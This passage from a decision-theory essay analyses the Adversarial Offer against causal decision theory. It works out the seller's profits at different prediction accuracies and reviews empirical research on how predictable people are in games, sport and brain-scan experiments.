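which is more than 2 for every e above zero. This is the range of prizes that Oesterheld and Conitzer give.

The paper does not calculate the seller's profit for different prizes, but it follows from the formula. She earns more as the prize falls toward $2. At exactly $2 she would make 1 − 2(1 − a) = 2a − 1, or twice her edge over chance, but the buyer might then see no reason to buy. So she offers slightly more than $2 and earns slightly less than 2a − 1.

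| Accuracy | Prize at which she breaks even | Profit per sale with a $2.02 prize | Profit per sale with a $3 prize | Profit per sale as the prize approaches $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $2.00 | −$0.01 | −$0.50 | $0.00 |
| 0.51 | $2.04 | $0.01 | −$0.47 | $0.02 |
| 0.55 | $2.22 | $0.09 | −$0.35 | $0.10 |
| 0.60 | $2.50 | $0.19 | −$0.20 | $0.20 |
| 0.75 | $4.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 0.90 | $10.00 | $0.80 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

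With an accuracy of 0.51, the seller can offer a prize of anything from just over $2 to about $2.04. If she offers $2.02, the buyer thinks at least one box is worth $1.01 or more, so he expects to gain at least a cent by buying it for $1. She pays out the prize in 49 per cent of sales, which costs her an average of just under 99 cents per sale and leaves her about one cent. With an accuracy of 0.75, the range extends to $4. The original offer's $3 prize is in the middle of that range, and she could almost double her profit by cutting it to $2.02.

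Within this range, a buyer who follows CDT buys a box, while one who follows EDT declines. If the seller is equally accurate about both boxes, the EDT follower expects (1 − a)X from whichever box he buys. He declines if this is less than $1, which is exactly when the seller would profit. If the prize is above the range, followers of both theories buy, and the seller loses money.

A prize above $2 guarantees a sale whatever the buyer believes about her prediction. If she knows what he believes, she can sometimes offer less. Suppose he thinks it 65 per cent likely that she predicted B1. He values B2 at 0.65X, so he will buy it if the prize, X, is above about $1.54. If she is still right three times in four, a prize of $1.60 earns her an average of 60 cents per sale.

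An accuracy below one half doesn't protect the buyer for long either. If the predictor notices that she is right only 45 per cent of the time, she can reverse her predictions and be right 55 per cent of the time, so a buyer who regularly out-thinks her is also predictable. To leave her nothing to exploit, he must keep her accuracy at exactly one half, even after she has studied her mistakes.

A seller with a small edge needs many sales to make a reliable profit. With an accuracy of 0.51 and a prize of $2.02, she expects to make $10.20 from a thousand sales, but the standard deviation of her total is about $32, so she has only slightly more than a 60 per cent chance of being ahead. Her expected profit reaches two standard deviations only after about 39,000 sales, compared with about 110 in the original offer. A slightly biased buyer who meets her once has an expected loss of only about one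 cent. That loss still counts against CDT, since he could have avoided it by declining.

Newcomb's problem also requires only a small edge, at least in theory. EDT recommends taking one box if

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000,

where R is the predictor's accuracy. This holds for any accuracy above 0.5005. Neal adds that even if the large prize is only ten times the small one, an accuracy above 0.55 is enough. Nozick nevertheless presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal expects that many people would take one. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller with an accuracy of 0.60 makes almost 20 cents per sale from followers of CDT, whatever other people would choose.

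### More than two boxes

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss only two boxes, but the calculation extends to any number. Suppose there are n boxes at $1 each, and the seller puts X in every box except the one she predicts the buyer will take. Exactly n − 1 boxes are full, so his probabilities that each box is full add up to n − 1. At least one of them is therefore (n − 1)/n or more, and he is sure to buy if

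X > n/(n − 1).

Her expected profit is still 1 − (1 − a)X, so she makes money if X is below 1/(1 − a). Some prize meets both conditions whenever a is greater than 1/n, the accuracy of a blind guess. As the prize approaches its lower limit, her profit per sale approaches

1 − (1 − a) × n/(n − 1) = (na − 1)/(n − 1).

With three boxes and an accuracy of 0.40, the predictor can offer a prize of anywhere from just over $1.50 to about $1.67. She can make an average of almost (1.2 − 1)/2 = $0.10 per sale, even though she is wrong more often than right. With a prize of $1.55, she would average $0.07 per sale.

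Extra boxes also give the buyer more ways to be predictable. Suppose he tosses a fair coin to choose between the left and right boxes and never considers the middle one. If the seller knows this, she predicts the left box every time and is right half the time, compared with one third for a blind guess. She can then make up to 25 cents per sale, even though she cannot predict the coin. To leave her without an edge, he would have to choose each box with probability one third.

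A predictor who does worse than a blind guess still has useful information. If she is right only 20 per cent of the time with three boxes, the buyer takes one of the two boxes she didn't predict in the other 80 per cent of cases. By picking one of those two at random instead, she would be right 40 per cent of the time, compared with one time in three for a blind guess.

### Buyers who randomise unevenly

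A buyer who tosses a fair coin gains an average of at least $0.50 per purchase in the original offer. If the seller cuts the prize to $2.02, the buyer still gains, but only about a cent.

An uneven device protects him less, because a seller who knows q, his chance of taking B1, can always predict the likelier box. Unless q is 1/2, she can profit on average, making almost 20 cents per sale if q is 0.6 and almost four cents if it is 0.52.

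Here q is the probability that he takes B1 given everything the seller knows, which may differ from how often he takes it overall. A buyer who alternates between B1 and B2 takes each half the time, but anyone who saw his last purchase can predict the next one with certainty. If he favours B1 in the morning and B2 in the afternoon, his choices may balance out over a week, but a seller who knows the time of day can still predict them better than chance.

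Her method of prediction also matters. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a way to build a 75 per cent accurate predictor for Newcomb's problem. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it guesses at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and predicts whatever the simulated agent does. A seller who used this method would be right 75 per cent of the time about a buyer who always took the same box. Now suppose that he takes B1 60 per cent of the time, and that his real and simulated devices give independent results. The simulation then matches his actual choice with probability

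0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Since she guesses at random half the time, her overall accuracy is only 0.51.

She could run several simulations instead. Neal considers a predictor who runs three and predicts the majority choice. The middle column below shows the results of applying his formula to the sale.

| Buyer's chance of taking B1 | Accuracy from one simulation | Accuracy from the majority of three | Accuracy if she knows his chance |
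|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With enough simulations, she would almost always identify the more likely box, and her accuracy would approach the figure in the last column. Even a single simulation gives her an edge unless the chance is exactly one half.

A buyer who knows his own bias may be able to work out what the seller predicted. Suppose he plans to take B1 with probability 0.6, and he knows that the seller knows this and always predicts the likelier box. He then knows that she predicted B1 and that B2 is full. By CDT, he should ignore the device and take B2.

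Neal makes a similar point about his example in which everyone uses a chance device to choose in Newcomb's problem. Someone who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can deduce that the predictor expects him to take one box. Before using the device, he thinks the prediction is correct with probability 0.8, but he knows it will be correct if he takes one box and wrong if he takes both. His choice no longer gives him any evidence about what was predicted. The same holds for the biased buyer, so EDT would also recommend B2 if only his original plan influenced the seller.

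The seller may foresee that the buyer will abandon his plan. She would then predict B2, and if he foresaw that, he would go back to B1. With equal prizes, choosing each box with equal probability is the only plan he would have no reason to change after learning that she knew it. This does not show that CDT tells him to adopt that plan.

A buyer who doesn't know about his bias cannot respond in this way. Suppose he thinks his coin is fair, but it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the seller knows this. He considers both predictions equally likely, so neither box looks better and he lets the coin decide. With a prize of $2.02, he expects to gain a cent per purchase but loses about 19 cents on average. The buyer in the original offer knows how accurate the seller is but not which box she predicted, so he cannot use that knowledge to pick the full box.

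### Fixed prizes and costs

The seller can profit from a tiny edge only if she is free to choose the prize. If the prize is fixed at X dollars, she makes money only if X(1 − a) < 1, which requires an accuracy above 1 − 1/X. That threshold is 0.60 for a prize of $2.50, two thirds for $3 and 0.75 for $4. With a $3 prize, a buyer whose choice she could predict 60 per cent of the time would gain 20 cents per purchase on average, so a somewhat predictable buyer can be safe from a particular offer.

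This gives him little protection against a seller who designs the offer herself. She doesn't need to know how large her edge is, because a prize just above $2 is best for any edge. A prize that small also limits her risk. If she offers $2.02 and the buyer turns out to have a fair coin, she loses only one cent per sale on average, compared with 50 cents for a $3 prize. She can start with the small prize and stop if she isn't making money.

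If prices and prizes must be in whole cents, the smallest prize above $2 is $2.01, and the seller needs an accuracy above about 0.5025 to profit from a $1 box, even with no other costs. Real sales also have costs, such as those of collecting records or scanning brains. The buyer may also find a purchase too much trouble for an expected gain of one cent.

Suppose each sale costs the seller five cents, and the buyer would pay five cents to avoid the effort of buying. He is now sure to buy only if X/2 exceeds $1.05, so the prize must be more than $2.10. Her profit is 0.95 − (1 − a)X, so with a prize of $2.10 she needs an accuracy of about 0.548 to break even. She could not profit from a buyer whom she predicted correctly only 53 per cent of the time.

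The seller could respond by raising the stakes. If she charged $100 and raised the prize in proportion, while the costs stayed at five cents each, an accuracy of about 0.5005 would be enough. But the buyer might then begin to care about risk. At a price of $1,000 and a prize of $2,020, someone who thinks the boxes equally likely to be full sees roughly even chances of winning $1,020 and losing $1,000. Many people would refuse that bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer is risk-neutral and leave out the costs of running the sale. Without these assumptions, a somewhat predictable buyer can still be safe in practice, as long as the seller's edge is too small to cover her costs at stakes he would accept.

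### Average accuracy

A seller with many customers needs an edge only on average. Suppose that one buyer in ten is perfectly predictable and the other nine toss fair coins. Her overall accuracy is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,

so she can make almost ten cents per sale even if she cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart. With a prize of $2.10, ten typical sales earn her $1 from the predictable buyer and cost her an average of five cents on each of the others. She keeps 55 cents. The buyers with coins make a small gain, and the predictable buyer pays for it as well as for her profit.

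If the seller could pick out the predictable buyer, she would sell only to him. Whether or not she can, a buyer with a fair coin protects only himself, not other followers of CDT. So a causalist can't show that the theory is safe just by pointing to some followers who are unpredictable.

The seller also doesn't need to be equally accurate about both boxes. Suppose 60 per cent of her customers take B1, and she predicts B1 for everyone. She is right about everyone who takes B1 and wrong about everyone who takes B2, so her overall accuracy is 0.60. She makes almost 20 cents per sale without examining anyone.

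The same record would not be enough to make CDT and EDT disagree in Newcomb's problem. Neal reports Isaac Levi's argument that high overall accuracy leaves the problem underspecified, because applying EDT requires the predictor's accuracy for each choice separately. For the closely related Prisoner's Dilemma, David Lewis took the unweighted average of these two accuracies, and EDT's advice depends on whether this average exceeds 0.5005. A predictor who always makes the same prediction is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other. Her average is exactly 0.5, so she has no skill by Lewis's measure. The seller's profit depends on a weighted average, because correct predictions about the more popular box earn her more.

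If a buyer knew that she always predicted B1, he would take B2, as both theories recommend, and find it full. She profits from customers who do not know how she predicts. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the Adversarial Offer, the buyer knows the seller's accuracy and still loses money, so the case against CDT is stronger there.

### Unequal prizes

So far, the prizes have been equal, and the buyer has been safe whenever the seller could not beat a blind guess. If the prizes are unequal, the buyer can lose even then. Suppose the seller offers $3 in B1 and $6 in B2, and again fills only the box she predicts the buyer will not take. Each box now costs $2.

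Let q be his chance of taking B1. If she predicted B1, only B2 is full, and he receives $6 with probability 1 − q. If she predicted B2, only B1 is full, and he receives $3 with probability q. His average receipts are the same in both cases if

6(1 − q) = 3q,

which gives q = 2/3. He then receives $2 on average whatever she predicts. With any other mix, his receipts would be below $2 for one of her predictions, and a seller who knew the mix would make that prediction. Game theorists call these probabilities his minimax mix, because they secure the highest average payoff he can guarantee against an opponent who knows them.

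| How the buyer chooses | Average receipts if she predicted B1 | Average receipts if she predicted B2 | Her best profit per sale at a price of $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B1 | $0.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Fair coin | $3.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| B1 with probability 2/3 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| Always B2 | $6.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 |

A seller who faces the minimax mix can predict B1 every time and be right two times in three, but she still gains nothing, because each wrong prediction costs her $6. If the buyer instead chooses by flipping a fair coin, the seller is right only half the time, but the buyer loses 50 cents per purchase on average. The seller always predicts B2, so each wrong prediction costs her only $3. When the prizes are unequal, an accuracy above one half is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for her to profit.

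A follower of CDT is sure to buy here if the price is slightly below $2, because he always values at least one box at $2 or more. If he thinks the probability that the seller predicted B1 is more than one third, B2 is worth more than $2 to him. If he thinks it is less than one third, B1 is worth more than $2, and at exactly one third, both boxes are worth $2. At a price of $1.90, the seller makes 40 cents per sale from a buyer who chooses by tossing a fair coin and loses 10 cents per sale to one who uses the minimax mix.

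Some differences between the boxes do not change the mix. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a version of the original offer in which B1 always contains an extra cent. If the buyer takes B1 with probability q, he receives on average 0.01q + 3(1 − q) dollars if the seller predicted B1, and 3.01q dollars if she predicted B2. These are equal at q = 1/2, so a fair coin still protects him. He gets the extra cent whenever he takes B1, whatever she predicted, so it gives her no reason to favour one prediction. The $3 and $6 prizes do, because they make one kind of mistake cost her more than the other.

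"Completely unpredictable" must therefore mean that nothing the seller knows when she fills the boxes lets her make the buyer's average receipts less than the price he pays. It isn't enough that she guesses right no more than half the time. With n equal prizes, he must be equally likely to choose each box, given everything she knows. With unequal prizes, he needs the minimax mix for those prizes, and his device must give her no clue to its result.

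A buyer who meets this standard against one seller may fail it against another with better records. He may also fail it on the next offer, since the seller chooses the prizes and a mix that suits one pair may lose money on another. A fair coin can still help if he tosses it more than once. For the $3 and $6 boxes, he could toss it twice, take B2 on two heads, take B1 on one head and one tail, and start again on two tails. This gives B1 a probability of exactly two thirds. Without a coin or another device, he would have to produce these probabilities in his head.

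## How predictable people are when they try not to be

Economists and psychologists have studied how well people can make themselves unpredictable without a coin, mostly in repeated games where a player loses if an opponent can foresee his moves. Most players' moves had patterns, which usually let a guesser do only a few percentage points better than chance, but a seller who chooses her own prize can profit from an edge of that size.

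### Laboratory games

In O'Neill's *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (1987), each of 25 pairs of people played a simple card game 105 times. On each play, both players chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker, and the winner received five cents. The minimax mix is to choose the joker 40 per cent of the time and each other card 20 per cent of the time. On average, the players' choices matched these figures almost exactly, but individuals varied more than they would have if everyone had played the minimax mix. One person chose the joker on 16 per cent of plays and another on 72 per cent.

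The order of the choices was more predictable. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalysed O'Neill's data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on their own earlier ones. Players did not get closer to minimax play with experience. Walker and Wooders (2001) tested the same data in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same kind of choice. Of the 50 players, 15 failed the test at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 2.5 expected if everyone had chosen randomly. Thirteen of the 15 failed because they switched between the joker and the other cards too often.

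Walker and Wooders, citing earlier work in psychology, note that people who try to invent a random sequence usually switch too often. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, a run of at least six heads or six tails turns up about four times in five. People inventing a sequence tend to end such a run sooner, because a long run doesn't look random to them. An opponent who knows this can bet that their next choice will differ from their last.

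Some of O'Neill's players also reacted to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal infer that these players did not believe their opponents were following the minimax mix. A player who tries to exploit an opponent's pattern can become predictable himself, as in Foster and Young's game with treats.

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option at random with probability one third cannot be exploited. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students play for cash in groups of six for 300 rounds. A computer randomly paired the members of each group in every round. They left out one group, in which everybody settled on rock.

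The other 354 players chose rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 33 per cent and scissors 32 per cent. They may have chosen rock slightly more often because it was the leftmost option on the screen. The profit formula for three boxes implies that if buyers had the same bias, a seller could make up to four cents per dollar by always predicting the leftmost box. Some players were much more biased. In the sessions where a win paid exactly twice as much as a tie, one player chose rock 60 per cent of the time. A seller who knew a buyer had this bias could make up to 40 cents per dollar.

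Even players who used each move about equally often did not choose independently from round to round. After a win, they were considerably more likely to repeat the winning move than to play either of the other two. After a loss, they tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one, except in the sessions with the smallest prize for winning. For example, a player who had just lost with rock to paper would tend to play scissors next.

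These habits also showed up in whole groups, which drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, and back to rock. A full cycle took 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoffs, and the drift did not fade in the second half of the session. Wang and colleagues reproduced the drift with a model in which each player responds only to his last win, loss or tie. A later review, *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), cautions that this model describes the behaviour without explaining it, and that the responses may come from a simpler kind of learning. A seller would need only the description to predict what buyers will do. But the random pairing made it hard for the students to study any one opponent, so they had less reason to hide their habits than a buyer facing a professional predictor would.

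### Programs that guess the next move

In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built machines that played matching pennies against people. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations by whether the player had won or lost each of his last two plays and whether he had changed his choice between them. It stored what he did next in each. If he had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise, it guessed at random.

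A method like this can succeed against someone who chooses heads and tails equally often. Suppose a player repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one, each 60 per cent of the time. A guesser who knows this and saw the last result is right 60 per cent of the time, which would be worth up to 20 cents per dollar in the sale.

Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a modern program that plays rock-paper-scissors online and uses data from other players to predict its opponent's next move. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost, which means it won about 62 per cent of the rounds that weren't ties. If a third of all rounds were ties, which is only a guess, it won about 41 per cent of the total. It wins a round only when it predicts the opponent's move correctly, so that would also be its accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for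 blind guessing. With that accuracy, a seller with three boxes could make up to 12 cents per dollar.

Such a lead over so many rounds cannot be due to luck, but it is weak evidence about people who are trying to be unpredictable. The figure is a website's running total, with no controls on who played or how. Most visitors probably had nothing to lose, and they may have played carelessly, entered obvious sequences to see how the program responded, or stopped after a few rounds.

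### Professional athletes

Tennis players have more at stake, and they practise for years. A server doesn't want the receiver to predict whether the ball will go left or right. Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves from ten important men's matches played between 1974 and 1997. If a receiver guards the two sides in the minimax proportions, the server wins equally often on each. The servers won 64 per cent of points when they served left and 65 per cent when they served right. Walker and Wooders also compared the two sides separately for each server and each half of the court, and found a significant difference in only one of 40 cases, when they would have expected two by chance.

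The servers still changed direction too often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, confirmed this with ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Both men and women switched too often, and women did so more. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have more to lose from a predictable serve, since 8.7 per cent of their first serves are aces, compared with 4.4 per cent for women. Among men, higher-ranked players were closer to the right rate of switching than lower-ranked ones.

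Gauriot and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a player who serves to each side equally often and has just served right. They estimate the probability that the next serve also goes right at 0.418 for a man and 0.341 for a woman. Someone who always guessed a change would then be right 58 per cent of the time for men and 66 per cent for women. These figures appear too high. The calculation implicitly uses an even chance of either side after a left serve, but such a player would serve left more than half the time overall, contrary to the assumption of equal frequency. If the tendency to switch is equally strong after both kinds of serve, the same regression implies accuracies of about 54 per cent for men and 58 per cent for women. These agree with the average correlations between successive serves that Gauriot and colleagues report, −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. In the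 sale, these accuracies would be worth up to 8 and 16 cents per dollar.

Tennis players may sometimes be right to switch serve direction often. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, point out that a receiver may return a serve better if the previous one went to the same place. The server's best mix then depends on the last serve, and a server who follows it will change direction more than half the time. As with boxes that hold unequal prizes, he can be somewhat predictable without losing anything. They also found that, for most of the elite players they studied, the chance of winning differed between serve directions once they allowed for the score, recent serves and serves aimed at the body. They estimate that Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing better directions, if Djokovic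 did not adapt.

The best evidence that people can avoid being exploited comes from penalty kicks in football. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 of them and studied 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. According to Gauriot and colleagues, he found that only two of the kickers scored at significantly different rates on the left and the right. He also reported that players' choices did not depend on their earlier ones. However, 30 kicks can reveal only a large bias, and the analysis treats a kicker's opponents as identical, though they were usually different goalkeepers.

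It is also unclear whether athletes can use this skill elsewhere. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers followed the minimax mix in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data did not support it. A footballer who is hard to predict when taking penalties may therefore be as predictable as most people when choosing between two boxes.

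### Brain scans

A seller might also try to read the choice from the buyer's brain. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half second, and the participants reported which letter was showing when they decided. The researchers trained a program to recognise the brain activity that preceded each choice. Activity near the front of the brain helped to predict the choice seven seconds before the participants made it. The scanner's signal lags behind the brain's activity, so the predictive information may have been present up to ten seconds before the choice.

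*Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a later review, puts the accuracy at only 55 to 60 per cent, which would be worth 10 to 20 cents per dollar. A guesser could do about as well in women's tennis by always betting on a change of direction. The participants also had no opponent and no reason to hide their choices.

One objection is that the program may have picked up traces of the previous choice. Since people tend to alternate too much, these traces could help predict the next choice even if the brain had not begun to prepare it. Soon and colleagues said in 2008 that they had ruled this out. In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues 2014), they argued again that the signals match the coming choice better than the last one. They could point to two further studies with similar findings, including *Tracking the Unconscious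 Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, but these came from the same research group. If the signals only reflected the last choice, a seller could write that choice down instead of buying a scanner.

A prediction made ten seconds before the choice also comes too late for the Adversarial Offer, where the seller fills the boxes the day before. To use such a prediction, she would have to put the buyer in a scanner and have a machine fill the boxes in the last few seconds before he chose.

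### How many choices it takes to establish an edge

A seller with a good record may only have been lucky. Suppose that she predicts n choices between two boxes in advance, and that the buyer is in fact completely unpredictable. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average is likely to stray, the probability that she is right in at least a fraction 1/2 + e of cases is no more than

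exp(−2ne²).

To bring this down to 5 per cent, she needs

n = ln(20)/(2e²), or about 1.5/e².

For an observed accuracy of 0.55, that is about 600 choices, and for 0.51 it is about 15,000. With three boxes, the same formula applies if e is her accuracy minus one third. The table uses this formula with the accuracies above.

| What the seller predicts | Accuracy | Greatest profit per dollar | Choices needed |
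|---|---|---|---|
| The leftmost of three options, as in Wang and colleagues' game | 0.36 | $0.04 | 2,100 |
| The next move, like the online program (if a third of rounds were ties) | 0.41 | $0.12 | 250 |
| A change of direction, men's tennis | 0.54 | $0.08 | 940 |
| A change of direction, women's tennis | 0.58 | $0.16 | 230 |
| The choice that the brain scan indicates | 0.55–0.60 | $0.10–$0.20 | 600–150 |

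Hoeffding's bound is conservative. The usual normal approximation requires only about 270 choices at an accuracy of 0.55 and 6,800 at 0.51. But both calculations assume that the seller's observed accuracy equals her true accuracy, and about half the time it will be lower. If she wants a 95 per cent chance of passing the test, Hoeffding's bound requires four times as many choices, or about 2,400 instead of 600 at a true accuracy of 0.55.

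She also has to choose her rule before she tests it. If she tries 100 rules on the same record and keeps the best, one is likely to look good by luck. She can correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent level by 100, but at 0.55 she then needs about 1,500 choices instead of 600.

Most individual records in these studies are too short to meet this standard. O'Neill's players made 105 choices each, enough to establish an edge of about 12 percentage points over a fixed chance level. Walker and Wooders had about 76 serves for each player and side of the court. A small bias in one person is easy to miss in samples of this size, although the pattern is clear when researchers combine data from many people.

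### From repeated games to a single sale

Most of these methods depend on earlier choices by the same person. A guesser who bets on a change of direction needs to know where the last serve went, and Shannon's machine needed the last two plays. The seller can't use such methods on a buyer she meets only once and whose past choices she has never seen, because he has no previous box to switch from or recent loss to react to.

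She would have to rely on tendencies that buyers share, such as a slight preference for the leftmost option, or on what she knows about people in his category. For that purpose, one choice from each of 600 buyers is as useful as 600 choices from a single buyer. The experiments on repeated play do not measure how much this would help her. The 36 per cent figure for rock comes closest, but it is an average over 300 rounds, and people's first choices may be more or less lopsided.

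The seller could also repeat the offer, and a follower of CDT would keep buying. Each sale would add to her record of his choices. He would know about the record and could try to vary his habits, but practice did not help O'Neill's players do so.

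## Whether causal decision theory tells the agent to randomise

People leave patterns in their choices even when it costs them money, so a buyer who wants to be unpredictable would do better to toss a coin. In the Adversarial Offer, a fair coin that the seller can't predict would turn the buyer's average loss into a gain. But CDT deserves credit for that gain only if it gives him a reason to toss the coin, and by its ordinary standard it never does.

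### Why a coin never looks better than a box

Suppose the buyer thinks it 65 per cent likely that the seller predicted B1. After paying the price, he expects to gain $0.95 from B2 and $0.05 from B1. A fair coin would give him each box half the time, so it is worth

0.5 × $0.95 + 0.5 × $0.05 = $0.50,

and he prefers B2. The same holds for any beliefs and any device. If the boxes are worth v1 and v2 to him, a device that picks B1 with probability q is worth

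q × v1 + (1 − q) × v2,

and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. The device can at best equal the better box. This calculation assumes that tossing a coin doesn't change what is in the boxes, which is true here because the seller filled them yesterday.

A follower of EDT sees a large difference between choosing a box himself and tossing a coin to choose it. If he decides on B1 himself, his decision is evidence that B1 is empty, and he expects to lose $0.25. If he takes B1 because the coin landed heads, and the seller could not foresee this, the result is not evidence about her prediction, and he expects to gain $0.50. A follower of CDT does not count his choice as evidence about the prediction in either case.

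As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, he will therefore consider tossing a coin only when the two boxes look equally good. Even then, CDT allows the toss but doesn't require it. He could settle every tie alphabetically, like the computer program considered earlier, and be perfectly predictable while still following CDT.

### A box with an extra cent

The seller can also make a tie unlikely with the extra cent in B1 that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention. Let p be the buyer's probability that she predicted B1, and suppose he is sure that she expected him to buy something. Before the price, B1 is worth 3(1 − p) + 0.01 dollars to him and B2 is worth 3p. These are equal only if

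6p = 3.01, or p = 3.01/6 ≈ 0.5017.

If the agent considers the two predictions equally likely, B1 is worth $1.51 to him and B2 is worth $1.50, so he takes B1. If the seller predicts this choice correctly three times in four, the agent gets back an average of 0.25 × $3 + $0.01 = $0.76 for the dollar he pays. If his estimate of p is instead 0.51, B2 is worth $1.53 and B1 is worth $1.48, so he takes B2.

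Orthodox CDT includes no process that would bring the buyer's beliefs to 0.5017. The theory's rule is to choose the option that looks best by the probabilities he has when he starts to consider the choice. A buyer who knows nothing about the seller might well start at exactly one half, because the boxes are so similar, but that similarity gives him no reason to start at 0.5017.

A fair coin would protect the agent only if he tossed it even when he thought one of the boxes was slightly better, and CDT forbids that.

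### Letting beliefs change during deliberation

Some causalists think that the orthodox calculation stops too early. If a buyer finds himself leaning towards B1, the seller may well have foreseen it, and they think he should take this into account before he acts. Brian Skyrms worked out a model of such deliberation, which Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both used to develop CDT.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that he will regret his decision. He illustrates the problem with a case from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. This is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would die too. Leaving the button alone is worth 0. He gives himself only a 1 per cent chance of being a psychopath, so pressing looks worth

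0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9.

But he also believes that if he does press the button, he is 90 per cent likely to be a psychopath. Once he is sure he will press it, pressing is worth only

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89,

and he wishes he had decided otherwise.

On Arntzenius's view, Johnny should respond to the first calculation by becoming only somewhat more confident that he will press the button, rather than by deciding at once. He should then revise his probability of being a psychopath and calculate again. An option gains probability only if it looks better than his present state of mind. The value of that state is normally the average of the options' values, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to take each. He repeats this process until his probabilities stop changing, which happens when he gives himself about a one in ten chance of pressing the button, because both options are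 then worth 0.

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can deliberate in the same way. When his deliberation settles, only options that tie for best can have any probability left. He always values at least one box at $0.50 or more, and declining is worth nothing, so only the two boxes can remain. If a is his probability of taking B1, his probability that the seller predicted B1 is again 0.25 + 0.5a. The table shows his deliberation when he starts with a strong leaning towards B1.

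| His probability of taking B1 | His probability that she predicted B1 | Expected gain from B1 | Expected gain from B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.65 | $0.05 | $0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | $0.35 | $0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

In the first three rows B2 looks better, so he shifts towards it, and each shift makes it look a little worse. If he starts to favour B2, B1 looks better and he shifts back. He stops shifting when he thinks he is equally likely to take either box. In this state of indecision, neither box is preferable, and something other than reasoning must settle the choice.

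Deliberation also offsets the extra cent. It moves the buyer until his probability of taking B1 is about 0.5033. His probability that she predicted B1 is then 0.5017, which gives the two boxes the same expected value.

His leaning towards B1 isn't always so slight, however, because it depends on how accurate he thinks she is. Suppose he thinks she is right only 51 per cent of the time, and she offers a $2.02 prize as well as the extra cent. His own leaning now tells him very little about her prediction, so the boxes don't look equally good to him until his probability of taking B1 reaches about 0.62. If he really takes B1 that often, a seller who knows it can predict B1 every time and make about 23 cents per sale. He has misjudged her accuracy, but the pattern she exploits comes from his own deliberation.

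### From indecision to a choice

A buyer who is evenly undecided still has to take a box, and deliberational causalists disagree about how he may choose. William Harper held that he must choose at random, with chances that match his final probabilities. Such an agent, Harper wrote, has reasoned himself "into becoming a chance device". Joyce would let him pick any option that still has some probability, using whatever tie-breaker he likes. Arntzenius thinks that the theory, strictly speaking, evaluates only the buyer's beliefs about what he will do, not the rationality of his acts.

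Arntzenius gives two reasons for rejecting the more natural view that a mixed decision is a decision to use a chance device. First, people hardly ever have a suitable device, and he doubts that there is one in "some convenient part of one's brain". Second, if they did have one, they would face a different decision problem, with a separate option for each of the infinitely many ways of setting the device. He admits that a decision theory that evaluates only beliefs is odd, and says he is not entirely happy with it.

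Of these three views, only Harper's requires the buyer to choose at random. On Joyce's view, he may still settle the tie alphabetically. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that solutions like Arntzenius's give the wrong expected utilities in many of the cases they were meant to solve, and tentatively defends Joyce's proposal. If Plommer is right, the better version of deliberational CDT lets the buyer be predictable.

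A partial answer is that a buyer who knows he settles ties alphabetically also knows he is about to take B1, so he is no longer undecided and B2 looks better to him. He can stay undecided only while he does not know how his tie-breaker will come out. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that a rational person's probabilities should match what he does in the long run. If he is often evenly undecided but takes the first box nine times in ten, he has ignored evidence about himself.

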